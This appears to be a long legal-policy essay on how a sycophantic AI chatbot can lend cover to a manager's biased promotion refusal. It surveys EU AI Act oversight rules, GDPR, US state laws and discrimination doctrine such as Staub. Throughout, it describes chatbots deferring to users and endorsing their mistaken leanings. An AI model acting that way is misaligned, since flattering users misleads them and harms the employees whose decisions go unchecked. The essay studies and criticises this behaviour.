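Long before chatbots, a loyal deputy could approve a bad decision, and a company could hire consultants to recommend redundancies it had already planned. The scheming chair in Rubel and colleagues' example needed only a committee to deflect responsibility. In the MIT study and in those by Leib and Ozer, an AI adviser changed the blame or punishment by about as much as a human one did. So for a single decision, AI agreement probably gives a manager no more protection from blame than human agreement does.

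The clearest difference between chatbots and consultants is cost. A company might pay consultants to justify closing a department, but it is unlikely to pay them to justify refusing one promotion. A chatbot can endorse every such refusal for almost nothing, so outside endorsement, once reserved for large decisions, can spread to small ones that nobody else examines.

Speed matters because the manager can ask again. In the earlier example, the AI agrees automatically half the time and otherwise judges correctly 80% of the time, so it endorses a mistaken leaning 60% of the time. If she asks three times and the answers are independent, the chance of at least one endorsement is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. Even an AI that never defers would endorse her mistake at least once in three attempts 49% of the time. Repeated answers from one model are usually more alike than this, so the real figures are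 likely to be lower, although she can also reword the question. A deputy would notice that she kept asking, but someone reading the file would see only the answer she liked.

A chatbot is a worse scapegoat than a human adviser, however. An employer can fire a consultant, and an appeal panel can ask the consultant to defend the advice. Leib and colleagues cite a study in which experienced managers who wanted to share responsibility preferred human advisers to algorithms. Other people seem willing to hand awkward choices to AI. Hüholt and Szech (2026) found that when a moral decision involved a real donation, people delegated it to AI more often than to a human. In NYU Engelberg Center's *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, about 35% of people dividing $10 with a stranger involved ChatGPT, even though doing so made the experiment much longer. Some may have been curious, and others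 may have wanted to feel less guilty, even if nobody else was watching.

A chatbot's apparent neutrality is harder to assess than a deputy's. Colleagues can discount what the deputy says because they know he depends on the manager for his next promotion, but a chatbot has no career to protect. Leib and colleagues cite research in which discrimination by an algorithm caused less moral outrage than discrimination by a person. Springer Nature Communities' *When humans hesitate, do we trust AI?* tentatively suggests that observers are less ready to infer prejudice or hostility from an AI's judgment. This is compatible with the distrust that Mok and colleagues found, since people can think a model's predictions are unfair without thinking that it dislikes women. The chatbot's lack of a motive would reassure human resources much less if the file included the manager's message to it, because that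 message might reveal the manager's motive.

That message is also the only thing that makes a chatbot's deference easier to detect than a deputy's. A private conversation in a corridor leaves no record, but many chatbots save their conversations. Anyone who obtained the manager's chat history could see that her doubts came before the paragraphs on adaptability.

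## What human-oversight rules require and what they miss

The law partly determines whether anyone keeps the manager's chat history or may read it. Rules on the use of AI in decisions about people rely heavily on human oversight, which requires that a person be able to monitor, question and override the system. These rules are based on the assumption that the machine may be wrong and a person should check it. In the promotion case, the manager asks the machine to check her own judgment. She makes both the initial and the final decision, so a regulator who asked whether a person had made the final decision would be reassured.

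### Oversight in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets its strictest duties for systems it classes as high-risk. It divides these duties between providers, which develop the systems, and deployers, the organisations that use them.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. The clause on automation bias mentions systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions, so its drafters had advisory systems in mind as well as systems that decide alone.

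Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training, and authority", and to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months if they control those logs. A deployer that controls the input data must also ensure that it is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. This is the closest the Act comes to addressing the manager's one-sided account of her employee, although the drafters were probably thinking of datasets, not a paragraph typed into a chat window.

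Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names. As far as they know, Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name any cognitive bias. They suggest that singling out automation bias may reflect a preference for human autonomy, with lawmakers willing to tolerate human mistakes as long as decision-making power does not shift to machines. This approach would tolerate a manager's mistake in rejecting sound advice because of a stereotype.

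A warning about automation bias could help her by making her doubt the chatbot's agreement, but it could also make her dismiss an objection, which is much better evidence than agreement. If the chatbot agrees automatically half the time and the warning persuades her to ignore it, she will be a little underconfident when it agrees and badly overconfident when it objects. Laux and Ruschemeier raise a similar concern about overcorrection. They note that providers have an incentive to encourage it, because the Act names only over-reliance, while deployers and the people affected suffer the consequences.

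Laux and Ruschemeier's main criticism is that the duty to enable awareness of automation bias falls explicitly on providers, who control only some of its causes. A provider can change the interface and the instructions, but the employer controls the workload, the training and whether anyone has to answer for the outcome. They think Article 26 can plausibly be read as giving deployers a matching duty, though the article doesn't mention automation bias. The gap is wider in the promotion case, since the provider controls neither the manager's stereotype nor how human resources reads her note.

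Enforcement would also be difficult, because awareness is a state of mind and a single decision, such as a refused promotion, rarely proves that bias influenced it. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who could examine records for signs such as decisions made too quickly. Even statistics may not settle the matter. In an example Laux and Ruschemeier discuss, a provider treats a selection rate for one group below 80% of another's as a sign of unfairness. If the rates are 30% for women and 40% for men, the ratio is 75%, but an overseer may still judge the process fair.

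None of the high-risk duties applies to employment systems yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect six days earlier. The new date for the category that includes employment is 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

The same law softened a duty that is already in force and covers ordinary AI systems as well as high-risk ones. Employers previously had to ensure that staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy, but now they have to take measures to support its development. An employer could comply by teaching managers that chatbots tend to agree with them, but the new wording doesn't require this.

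### Whether the manager's chatbot is high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists the uses that make a system high-risk. Under employment, point 4(a) covers recruitment and selection, and point 4(b) covers people already in work. Point 4(b) includes systems intended for decisions on promotion or dismissal, for allocating tasks according to personal traits or behaviour, and for monitoring or evaluating performance.

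The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret this entry broadly. Failing to promote someone counts as a decision. The entry also covers systems intended for cases in which a human formally decides but "significantly relies on the output", so adding a human to the process does not take a system out of the high-risk category. But "significantly relies" is an awkward test for an adviser that only agrees, because the manager could argue that she had already made up her mind and so relied on it very little.

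She would find that argument harder to make about performance evaluation. The European Commission treats this as a separate ground, which applies whether or not the evaluation affects pay or other formal terms, but it expects the evaluation to be systematic. One question about one employee probably isn't systematic, but an employer that made every manager ask the chatbot about every refusal would be much closer.

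The harder problem is that the Act classifies systems by their intended purpose, meaning the use the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The manager's own purpose doesn't normally count. For a general-purpose chatbot, there are therefore three possibilities.

The first is that the provider presents the chatbot as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. According to the general part of the European Commission's draft, the chatbot's intended purpose then includes those uses, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. The chatbot would be high-risk even if most customers used it to write emails. Terms of service that forbid using it for personnel decisions would not change this if the provider's advertisements showed managers using it that way.

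If the provider instead clearly excludes such decisions in all its materials, the chatbot is not high-risk on that account, and the manager is using it outside its intended purpose. She may have broken the terms of service, but Article 14 does not require the provider to make her aware of anything.

The third possibility concerns her employer. Under Article 25, an organisation that changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk can take on the duties of a provider. An employer that builds the chatbot into its promotion procedure might well take on those duties. The employer's position is less clear when a manager consults the chatbot once on her own initiative, perhaps from a personal account. The Act defines a deployer as someone using a system "under its authority", and an employer that never approved the chatbot could deny being a deployer. The Commission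 is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

An employer that orders a check on every refusal could therefore face heavy duties, while one that ignores how its managers use chatbots might face very few. This is a poor incentive because an employer can examine an official procedure much more easily than hundreds of private conversations.

### The exemption for improving finished work

Article 6(3) exempts a system on the Annex III list from high-risk status if it doesn't materially influence decisions. The provider must show that the system performs a narrow procedural task (such as sorting documents), improves the result of a completed human activity, detects departures from earlier decision patterns, or prepares for an assessment without making it.

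The European Commission interprets the second exemption narrowly, although it seems to fit the manager, who formed her view before she opened the chat. The human must have finished the work, and the system may only refine the result. The Commission notes that lawmakers deliberately wrote "improve" and not "review". A system that checks a human decision and offers a substantially different answer isn't improving that decision, so it doesn't qualify.

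The exemption therefore favours systems that don't change the decision. A chatbot that could tell the manager to promote the employee after all would fall outside it, while one that only polished the wording of her refusal could fall within it. This makes sense if the aim is to limit the power of machines, since a tool that can't change a decision can't impose its own bias on it. But a second opinion is useful only if it can differ from the first. The Commission does let an exempt system flag errors and contradictions in finished work. The system could point out that the manager's report praises the employee's adaptability on one page and doubts it on the next, as long as it didn't propose a different outcome.

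One of the Commission's examples of an exempt system closely resembles the promotion case. A consultancy's managers decide on promotions, give ratings and write their reasons. An AI writing assistant then makes the language clearer, matches it to the company's style and flags wording that may be biased. It creates no new content and changes no outcomes, and the managers must check the revised text.

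The manager's chatbot did more than this. Its paragraphs on adaptability were new content, and its answer to her question was an assessment. She couldn't call its work preparatory either, because the Commission excludes from that category any system intended to produce a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case.

But if she had written her refusal first and used the assistant only to tidy it, the exemption would probably apply. The assistant could still help launder a biased decision. Suppose her draft said that a younger colleague was keen, and the assistant flagged the word "younger". She might realise that age had influenced her and think again, or she might delete the word and keep the decision, leaving human resources with one less clue to the bias. The Commission's example requires her to check the revised text, but she is the person least likely to notice what it leaves out.

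The exemption for detecting departures from earlier decisions is more promising. The Act's preamble gives the example of a system that checks a teacher's grading for inconsistencies. A similar tool could compare the manager's refusal with her past promotion decisions and show that she had passed over three people in their late fifties with good records. The tool must run after she has made her assessment, and it may not replace or change that assessment without proper human review. Unlike a chatbot, it would work from a record she didn't select for the occasion.

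This exemption does not cover Annex III systems that profile people, which always count as high-risk. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work, reliability or likely behaviour. In one of the Commission's examples, a system that looks for inconsistent recruitment decisions loses the exemption because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. Another system keeps the exemption because it audits past hiring decisions for bias using anonymised data. An employer can therefore look for bias across the company with few formalities, but a tool that assessed this manager might have to meet the full high-risk requirements.

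The profiling rule probably also applies to her conversation, because the chatbot processed information about an identifiable man to judge how he would cope with change. If the chatbot's intended purpose includes promotion decisions, it is probably high-risk, and none of the four exemptions would apply.

Providers decide for themselves whether an exemption applies. They must document their reasoning and register the system in a public EU database, though the 2026 amendment simplified registration. National authorities can ask for the reasoning, overrule the decision and impose penalties for evasion. The guidelines are a draft, and even the final version will not bind the courts.

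Classifying the chatbot as high-risk would not guarantee an independent answer either. A provider could treat sycophancy as one of the risks it has to manage, but Articles 14 and 26 don't require anyone to show that the chatbot would have given the same assessment if the manager had leaned the other way.

### "Solely" automated decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. A refused promotion may well be significant enough. But the manager made the decision, so the word "solely" seems to exclude it.

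Regulators and courts have stretched the word "solely" in Article 22 of the GDPR somewhat. Guidance from European data protection authorities requires human involvement to be meaningful, so an employer can't avoid Article 22 by having someone sign whatever the computer produces. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. Both address people who rubber-stamp a machine's output. When an AI advisor defers to a manager instead, the manager is heavily involved in the decision, so a biased manager can pass the test for meaningful involvement more easily than a neutral one who simply accepts the output.

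The GDPR's right of access may be more useful to the employee. It covers personal data that his employer holds about him, which could include what the manager typed. But he would have to know or suspect that the conversation existed, and the employer might argue that it didn't control a private account.

### American thresholds

American states and cities differ on how large a part an AI must play in a decision before their rules apply. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers tools that screen candidates for jobs or employees for promotion, but only if they "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". Under the city's rules, a tool does this when the employer relies on its score or recommendation alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, including by a human. An AI adviser that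 only agrees with a manager never overrules her, and if she has known the employee for six years, she can plausibly say that she gave her own judgment more weight. Even if the law applied, its compulsory bias audit would not look for age bias, because it compares results by sex, race and ethnicity.

California's Civil Rights Council regulations on discrimination, in effect since October 2025, cover any computational process that "facilitates human decision making" about an employment benefit. A chatbot that helps a manager justify a refusal plausibly does that. Employers must also keep the related data for four years, which could preserve the manager's message to the chatbot. The state's privacy regulations are much narrower. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, and exclude cases where a person understands the output, considers it with other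 relevant information and has authority to change the decision. Businesses already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, in effect since January 2026, forbids employers to use AI in promotion and other personnel decisions if this "has the effect of subjecting employees to discrimination". If a manager consulted an AI but would have refused the employee anyway, the employer could argue that the discrimination was the manager's and that the AI had no such effect. But the amendment also requires employers to tell employees when they use AI for these purposes, whether or not it changes the result. The employee would then at least know to ask about the manager's conversation with the AI.

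Colorado's legislature passed a broader AI law in 2024 but, in 2025, postponed it to 30 June 2026 while arguments over its terms continued, so the 2024 wording is more useful as an example of a threshold than as a guide to current law. It applied when an AI system's output was a "substantial factor" in a decision, meaning that it assisted in the decision and was capable of altering the outcome. A sycophantic system that agrees automatically half the time can meet this test because it can still object and so alter an outcome, but one that always agreed might not, even though it would be the worst check on the human decision-maker.

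| Rule | Part the AI must play | Would an adviser that only agrees meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, promotion decisions | The human "significantly relies" on it (draft guidance) | Doubtful, if the manager had already decided |
| GDPR, Article 22 | The decision rests "solely" on it | No |
| New York City | It must "substantially assist or replace" discretion | Probably not |
| California, discrimination rules | It "facilitates" a human decision | Probably |
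| California, privacy rules | It replaces or substantially replaces the human decision | No, if the manager's involvement is real |
| Illinois, ban | Its use has a discriminatory effect | Doubtful |
| Illinois, notice | The employer uses it for a listed purpose | Probably |
| Colorado, 2024 wording | It assists and could alter the outcome | Only if it sometimes disagrees |

Most of these tests measure how much the AI changed the decision. The laundering argument concerns a decision that stayed the same when a real check might have changed it. The two broadest rules, in California and Illinois, are better suited to this because they depend only on whether the AI had a part in the process, but they also cover a great many harmless uses.

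### Oversight that legitimises what it fails to check

These rules could make matters worse if they reassure people without protecting anyone. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 policies and official documents from around the world. Twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions. Others were stricter. Canada, for example, requires humans to make the final decisions when federal agencies use high-risk systems.

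Green finds two flaws in policies that require human oversight of algorithms. First, most research suggests that people can't reliably provide the oversight the policies expect. Second, the policies therefore legitimise faulty algorithms, because an agency can answer its critics by pointing to the human in charge. Agencies and vendors can then blame any harm on the junior official who was supposed to catch the error.

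The laundering argument concerns the reverse case, in which an AI's approval legitimises a human's decision. An employer could use both, telling a regulator that a human made the decision and telling the employee that an AI had checked it. Both statements would be true, but neither the human nor the AI would have tested the manager's reasons.

Green would replace human oversight with institutional oversight as the main safeguard. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing, with evidence that the algorithm improves human decisions and that any proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. A benefits office that wanted an AI to give officials second opinions would therefore have to ask, before adopting it, whether the AI ever changes an official's mind when it should.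 The office would have trouble showing that a sycophantic chatbot does this.

The proposal fits the manager less well. It is designed for governments, and a private company has no equivalent of democratic approval, though it could still demand the written evidence. The proposal also does not cover someone who uses a chatbot without asking permission, because no institution has decided to adopt it.

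### The case for the rules

Lawmakers wrote these rules to deal with machines that mislead people, and the University of Washington hiring experiment suggests that the danger is real. Discrimination law already addresses managers' prejudice directly, so it would be unfair to call these rules a failure for not eliminating it too.

Green's pessimism about human overseers may also be too strong in some settings. The Danish recruiters described earlier seem to have partly corrected their AI's bias. Human oversight seems to work better when overseers have their own information and some reason to look for mistakes. The manager has the information but little reason to look for mistakes in an answer that agrees with her.

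The AI Act also requires documentation, logs and evidence of accuracy for high-risk systems, and training and authority for the people who oversee them. Such records could show when the manager stated her view and what the chatbot answered. They would let someone else discover that the answer wasn't independent of her view, though they wouldn't prevent the problem.

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define oversight as a deliberate human activity intended to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. They judge its effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe, so a human signature that doesn't reduce harm isn't effective oversight. They also warn that poor design can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

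Their framework separates the task layer, made up of the AI system and the people using it, from the oversight layer, made up of the people who watch both. The manager in the promotion case belongs in the task layer because she uses the chatbot, and an overseer has to consider her abilities and intentions. Under this framework, an employer couldn't count her as the overseer merely because she is human and made the final decision.

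Gaube and colleagues further divide the oversight layer into real-time overseers, who deal with single outputs; systemic overseers, who look for patterns over time; and compliance overseers, who enforce regulations and contracts. A human resources officer could act in real time by reading the manager's message before signing off. A systemic overseer could find patterns that no single file would show. If the chatbot had endorsed 97 of the last 100 refusals, the overseer would have good reason to test it for deference. If most of the refused employees were also over 55, the overseer would have good reason to look at the managers too.

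The framework is still a proposal. Its definition concerns the risks of using AI, so an employer could read it as covering only the chatbot's mistakes. But the definition includes risks from the system's "context of use", which could cover a bias the user already has. Someone would have to be assigned to look for that bias, with access to the conversations and enough authority to send a refusal back.

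## Employment discrimination law and the reviewed decision

Courts hearing discrimination claims examine the reasons for a decision, whereas regulators checking for human oversight examine whether a person made it. American courts have therefore dealt much more directly with the manager's bias, which is premise 1 of the laundering argument. They also have long experience with biased decisions that someone else reviewed.

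The two most relevant federal statutes are Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, and the Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967 (ADEA), which protects workers aged 40 and over. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, as the manager did if she refused the 58-year-old because she thinks older people can't adapt. Disparate impact means that a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification.

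According to The Regulatory Review's *Governing Algorithmic Discrimination* (2026), legal scholar Pauline Kim argues that these laws should in principle apply to both people and algorithms, but can be hard to apply to automated systems because they were designed for human decision-makers. The promotion case mostly avoids this problem because the decision-maker is human and a jury can judge her motive.

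### Pretext and honest belief

Few managers admit to discrimination, so courts usually apply a three-step test from *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973).

1. The employee presents facts that suggest discrimination. In a promotion case about age, he would typically show that he was over 40 and qualified, and that a substantially younger person got the post.
2. The employer states a legitimate reason for the decision, without having to prove it.
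3. The employee tries to show that this reason is a pretext, meaning that it is not the real reason, and that the real reason was his age.

A chatbot can help the employer at the second step by giving the manager several paragraphs on adaptability to draw from. The same paragraphs could hurt the employer at the third step. If she had promoted a 35-year-old who was just as slow with the last system, adaptability would look like an excuse. So would any reason that first appeared in the chatbot's reply, because she hadn't thought of it when she formed her view. A jury that disbelieves the employer's reason may infer discrimination, but doesn't have to.

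In *Gross v. FBL Financial Services* (2009), the Supreme Court added a requirement for age cases: the employee must prove that he would have got the promotion but for his age, although age need not be the only cause. The employer might answer that an AI considered the same facts and also recommended against promoting him, so a fair manager would have refused him too. This argument is weak if the AI tends to defer to its user, because its agreement is then little evidence of what a fair manager would have done.

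An employer can also win when its reason was mistaken. Under the honest-belief rule, courts ask whether the decision-maker sincerely believed the stated reason, even if it was inaccurate or unwise. If the manager had turned the employee down because the training records mistakenly listed someone else's failed course under the employee's name, the employee would have a legitimate grievance but probably no discrimination claim.

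Courts disagree about how careful the employer must have been. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, has said that even a foolish or baseless reason is enough if the employer honestly believed it. The Sixth Circuit, which covers Michigan, Ohio, Kentucky and Tennessee, set a stricter standard in *Smith v. Chrysler* (1998). The employer must have reasonably relied on particular facts it had at the time and made a reasonably informed and considered decision.

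A chatbot's agreement could help the employer under either version, because a manager who asks for a second opinion seems to be sincere and to have considered the matter. But the consultation taught the manager nothing new about the employee, since the chatbot had only the facts the manager gave it. A judge applying the Sixth Circuit's version should therefore give the consultation little weight, though a judge who doesn't know how chatbots respond to a stated opinion might give it much more.

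The honest-belief rule causes the most trouble when the manager hasn't noticed her own stereotype. She sincerely believes the employee is slow to adapt, but she believes it partly because he is 58. In *Hazen Paper Co. v. Biggins* (1993), the Supreme Court said that firing an older employee because of a belief that competence declines with age is the very essence of age discrimination. In *Thomas v. Eastman Kodak* (1999), a race case, the First Circuit accepted that an evaluation distorted by unthinking stereotypes can be disparate treatment even if the evaluator meant no harm. Not every court has gone that far. A manager who became more confident after talking to a chatbot may also testify more convincingly to her own good faith.

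### *Staub* and cat's paw liability

In many companies, a superior or a human resources officer makes the formal decision on a manager's recommendation. That person may be unbiased, but under the doctrine of cat's paw liability, the employer can still be liable if a biased employee's influence caused the decision. The name comes from a fable in which a monkey flatters a cat into pulling roasting chestnuts out of a fire, then takes them. With a sycophantic AI, the tool instead flatters the person with the biased aim.

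The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011). Vincent Staub was a hospital technician and an Army reservist, and two of his superiors resented his military duties. One of them, Janice Mulally, told a colleague that she wanted to "get rid of him". She gave him a written warning for breaking a rule that, according to Staub, didn't exist. The warning ordered him to report to a supervisor whenever he had no patients. The other superior, Michael Korenchuk, later told the head of human resources, Linda Buck, that Staub had left his desk without telling a supervisor. Staub replied that he had left Korenchuk a voicemail.

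Nobody accused Buck of hostility to reservists. She read Staub's personnel file and fired him, citing the order in the warning. He filed a grievance claiming that Mulally had invented the original allegation. Buck didn't ask Mulally about it, but discussed the matter with another personnel officer and kept to her decision. A jury awarded Staub $57,640. The Seventh Circuit overturned the verdict because Buck had looked beyond what the two supervisors told her. The court did not require a decision-maker to be "a paragon of independence".

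All eight justices who took part disagreed with that result. The majority held that an employer is liable if a supervisor's biased act was meant to cause a decision against the employee and was a proximate cause of it, meaning the connection was not too remote. Buck's own judgment did not break the connection, because an injury can have several proximate causes. Under the hospital's view, any employer could have protected itself by giving the power to fire to an isolated official who reviewed personnel files.

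The hospital also argued that an independent investigation should clear the employer, but the U.S. Supreme Court refused to make this a general rule. An employer escapes liability if its investigation leads to the same action for reasons unrelated to the supervisor's biased act. But the biased report may still be a cause if the investigator takes it into account without finding the action entirely justified apart from it. An investigator who relies on the supervisor's facts has, in the majority's words, "effectively delegated the factfinding portion of the investigation to the biased supervisor".

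Justice Alito, joined by Justice Thomas, wanted a narrower rule that would hold an employer liable when the official rubber-stamps a biased recommendation or ignores a warning that the information may be tainted. The employer would not be liable if the official investigated reasonably and found too little evidence to dispute the information. In his view, an official does not delegate a decision by believing a supervisor, just as a judge does not delegate one by believing a witness. The majority replied that a witness has no part in the events on trial, while a supervisor exercises authority on the employer's behalf.

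*Staub* does not fit the promotion case exactly. It interpreted a statute protecting military service, under which discrimination need only be "a motivating factor". Title VII has similar wording, but the ADEA does not. In *Sims v. MVM* (2013), the Eleventh Circuit therefore required an employee in an age case to show that the supervisor's bias was a but-for cause of the decision. The majority in *Staub* also wrote about supervisors who act out of hostility. A manager who wants the employee turned down, but hasn't noticed that his age is influencing her, clearly intends the result, but it is debatable whether she has the necessary motive.

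### Reviews that did and did not break the chain

In *Parker v. United Airlines* (2022), the Tenth Circuit found that a review had broken the causal chain. Jeannie Parker, who booked flights by telephone, had taken family and medical leave. Her supervisor accused her of avoiding customers' calls and recommended firing her. Deschenaux (2022) reports in *No 'Cat's Paw' Liability if Decision-Makers Conducted Their Own Investigations* that the airline was not liable even if the leave had provoked the supervisor to retaliate. The Employer Handbook's *Need a way to neutralize a supervisor's potentially biased employment decision* gives two reasons for such a result: other decision-makers investigated separately without relying on the supervisor, and the employee had an appeal that she admitted could have restored her job.

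The Second Circuit reached the opposite result in *Vasquez v. Empress Ambulance Service* (2016). Andrea Vasquez, an ambulance worker, complained that a colleague had sent her a sexual photograph. According to her complaint, he then altered messages he had exchanged with somebody else so they seemed to come from her, and gave managers printouts of selected parts. Vasquez offered to show them her phone, but they refused to look and fired her for sexual harassment. The court let her retaliation claim proceed, because an employer that negligently acts on a colleague's retaliatory accusation can be liable. The case was at an early stage, so the judges had to assume her account was true.

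The managers in *Vasquez* did investigate, and their documents looked persuasive, but the accuser had chosen those documents and nobody compared them with Vasquez's. Vasquez alleged forgery, which is much worse than anything the manager who used the chatbot did. But that manager also chose what information the chatbot received, and its reply made the manager's account look like more than one person's opinion.

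### The AI's agreement as a review

If the manager has the final say, the employee doesn't need a cat's paw theory. The manager made the decision for the employer, so her discriminatory motive is enough, even if the chatbot was unbiased. The chatbot's agreement matters only as evidence of whether the manager's stated reason was genuine.

If a neutral superior makes the final decision, the employer could say that two reviewers, one human and one AI, backed the manager's recommendation. *Staub* predates chatbots, so courts would have to apply it by analogy. The most important fact is where the reviewers got their information.

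| What the superior does before approving the refusal | Source of the facts | Likely result under the *Staub* majority's approach |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the manager's file and the AI's agreement | The manager | Her bias can remain a cause |
| Puts the manager's facts to a new chatbot without revealing her view | The manager | Her bias can remain a cause |
| Reads past appraisals, talks to the employee and finds the refusal justified without relying on her account | Mostly others | The link probably breaks |

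The second row shows that the independence discussed so far may not be enough for a court. A new chatbot that doesn't know the manager's view can't defer to it, but its assessment still rests on the facts she selected. In *Staub*'s terms, the superior would have delegated the factfinding twice.

Under Justice Alito's approach, the employer's liability depends on how the superior used the AI's reply. A superior who signed because the AI agreed would be rubber-stamping, but one who read the reply closely, questioned the manager about it and was persuaded might not be, and the employer would have a reasonable defence. A well-written but deferential reply could make a thin review look more thorough. An objection from the AI would have the opposite effect, since it might put the superior on notice that something was wrong.

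Cunningham-Parmeter (2023), in *Discrimination by Algorithm*, examines another case in which human bias reaches an employer through software. Companies ask customers to rate workers, and algorithms use the ratings in employment decisions. Some customers may give low ratings for racist or sexist reasons, which can harm workers even if the algorithm itself is unbiased. But a customer isn't the employer's agent in the way a supervisor is, so the employee in the promotion case can more easily hold the employer responsible.

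### Procedures that courts accept as fairness

The sociologist Lauren Edelman gives reason to doubt that courts will look this closely. In her account of what she called symbolic compliance, discrimination laws are ambiguous, so employers don't know exactly how to comply. To protect employers, personnel managers and lawyers recommend formal procedures such as written evaluations and grievance systems. These spread until they seem like ordinary good practice. Judges then begin to treat their existence as evidence of fair treatment, without asking whether they work.

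She and her colleagues tested the idea in *When Organizations Rule* (2011), using 1,024 federal employment discrimination decisions from 1965 to 1999. They separated opinions that merely mentioned an employer's procedures from those that treated the procedures as relevant and those that deferred to them, inferring fairness from the fact that the procedures existed. Deference became more common over the period.

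AI consultation could follow the same path. An employer might start by requiring an "AI fairness review" of every refused promotion. Its lawyers would mention the reviews when they defended a claim, and other employers would copy the policy. After a few years, a judge might decide whether a manager was careful by whether they had consulted an AI. Courts could easily give the reviews weight under the Sixth Circuit's version of the honest-belief rule, because a mandatory AI review sounds like part of a reasonably informed and considered decision. If the AI agreed with nearly every manager, courts would give employers credit for a procedure that rarely changed a result.

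This worry has limits. Edelman's sample ended more than a decade before *Staub*, in which the majority refused to clear an employer merely because it had investigated. Courts may also be right to give credit to some procedures. Parker's appeal was more than a formality because it went to someone who could have given her job back. The difference is whether the procedure could have changed the outcome, and an employer that uses a chatbot could be required to address this by producing records of the cases in which a manager changed course.

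### Suits in which the machine allegedly chose

In the best-known American lawsuits over AI in employment, the plaintiffs instead allege that software screened them out. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's screening software and was rejected every time, often within minutes. He sued Workday in 2023, and his complaint named none of the employers. Workday denies the allegations.

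*Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) traces the case through the federal court in Northern California. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but allowed disparate-impact claims to continue, on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025, she gave preliminary approval for other applicants to join a nationwide claim under the ADEA. Workday disclosed that its software had processed about 1.1 billion applications during the relevant period.

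According to headlines collected in Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, California claims survived in June 2026, and in July the judge refused to let Workday appeal midway through the case on whether job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the ADEA. HR Dive reports that the full Seventh and Eleventh Circuits have both ruled that applicants cannot, which supports Workday's position. The law firm Duane Morris stresses that the June decision was not a final ruling on the merits.

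In another June ruling, the judge held that attorney-client privilege protected Workday's bias-testing data, so the company didn't have to hand it over. If an employer's lawyers arranged to test its chatbot for deference and found that it agreed with almost every manager, the employer might try to use the same privilege to keep the results from an employee.

Chang defends the theory that a vendor can be liable as an agent. Title VII defines an employer to include "any agent" of an employer but doesn't define "agent", so Chang argues that courts should use the ordinary common-law meaning, which is someone who acts on another's behalf and subject to their control. Although employers can't inspect Workday's decision rules, Chang argues that the right to control is enough, and that employers keep it because they can switch features off, check the results, overrule individual recommendations or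 end the contract.

Whether a software vendor counts as an agent also depends on how much of the decision the employer has handed over. Chang would treat the vendor as an agent if its software rejects candidates by itself, but would treat a plain candidate database as a tool. Software that makes recommendations falls between the two, and its vendor would be an agent if recruiters almost never overruled the software.

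That test could be misleading when the adviser is deferential. Suppose managers and a promotion chatbot end up agreeing 98% of the time. If the chatbot gives its recommendation first, that rate suggests that the chatbot is deciding and the managers are rubber-stamping. If the managers state their views first and the chatbot goes along with them, the same rate suggests that the managers are deciding.

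The provider of an ordinary chatbot would probably not be an agent under Chang's approach. Chang compares *Mobley* with *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case that OpenAI won in a Georgia court in 2025. A journalist had asked ChatGPT a question and recognised within about 90 minutes that the answer was false. He chose the prompt and judged the output, so he remained the decision-maker. The manager did the same, so responsibility for the refusal would stay with her employer.

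In July 2026, 26 Meta employees sued over the company's plan to lay off about 8,000 people, alleging that the layoffs targeted workers on medical, parental or family leave (Ortutay and Olson, 2026, *26 Meta employees accuse Mark Zuckerberg of using AI to target 8,000*). According to Carlton Fields' *Lawsuit Challenges Meta's Use of Artificial Intelligence to Make Layoff Decisions*, they allege that AI systems scored their activity from data such as keystrokes, emails and browser history, and ranked their use of AI tools. They say Meta made no allowance for leave or disability, so people who were away looked unproductive.

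Meta says humans made all the decisions. On 17 July, Judge William Orrick refused to temporarily block the layoffs. Wiessner reports in *Meta employees' lawsuit shows that if AI fires you, proving it is* that Orrick said the employees "were not in the rooms where it happened" and had no evidence to rebut the company's account. The employees had also signed agreements to take employment disputes to arbitration, a private process in which they can't bring a class action or put their case to a jury.

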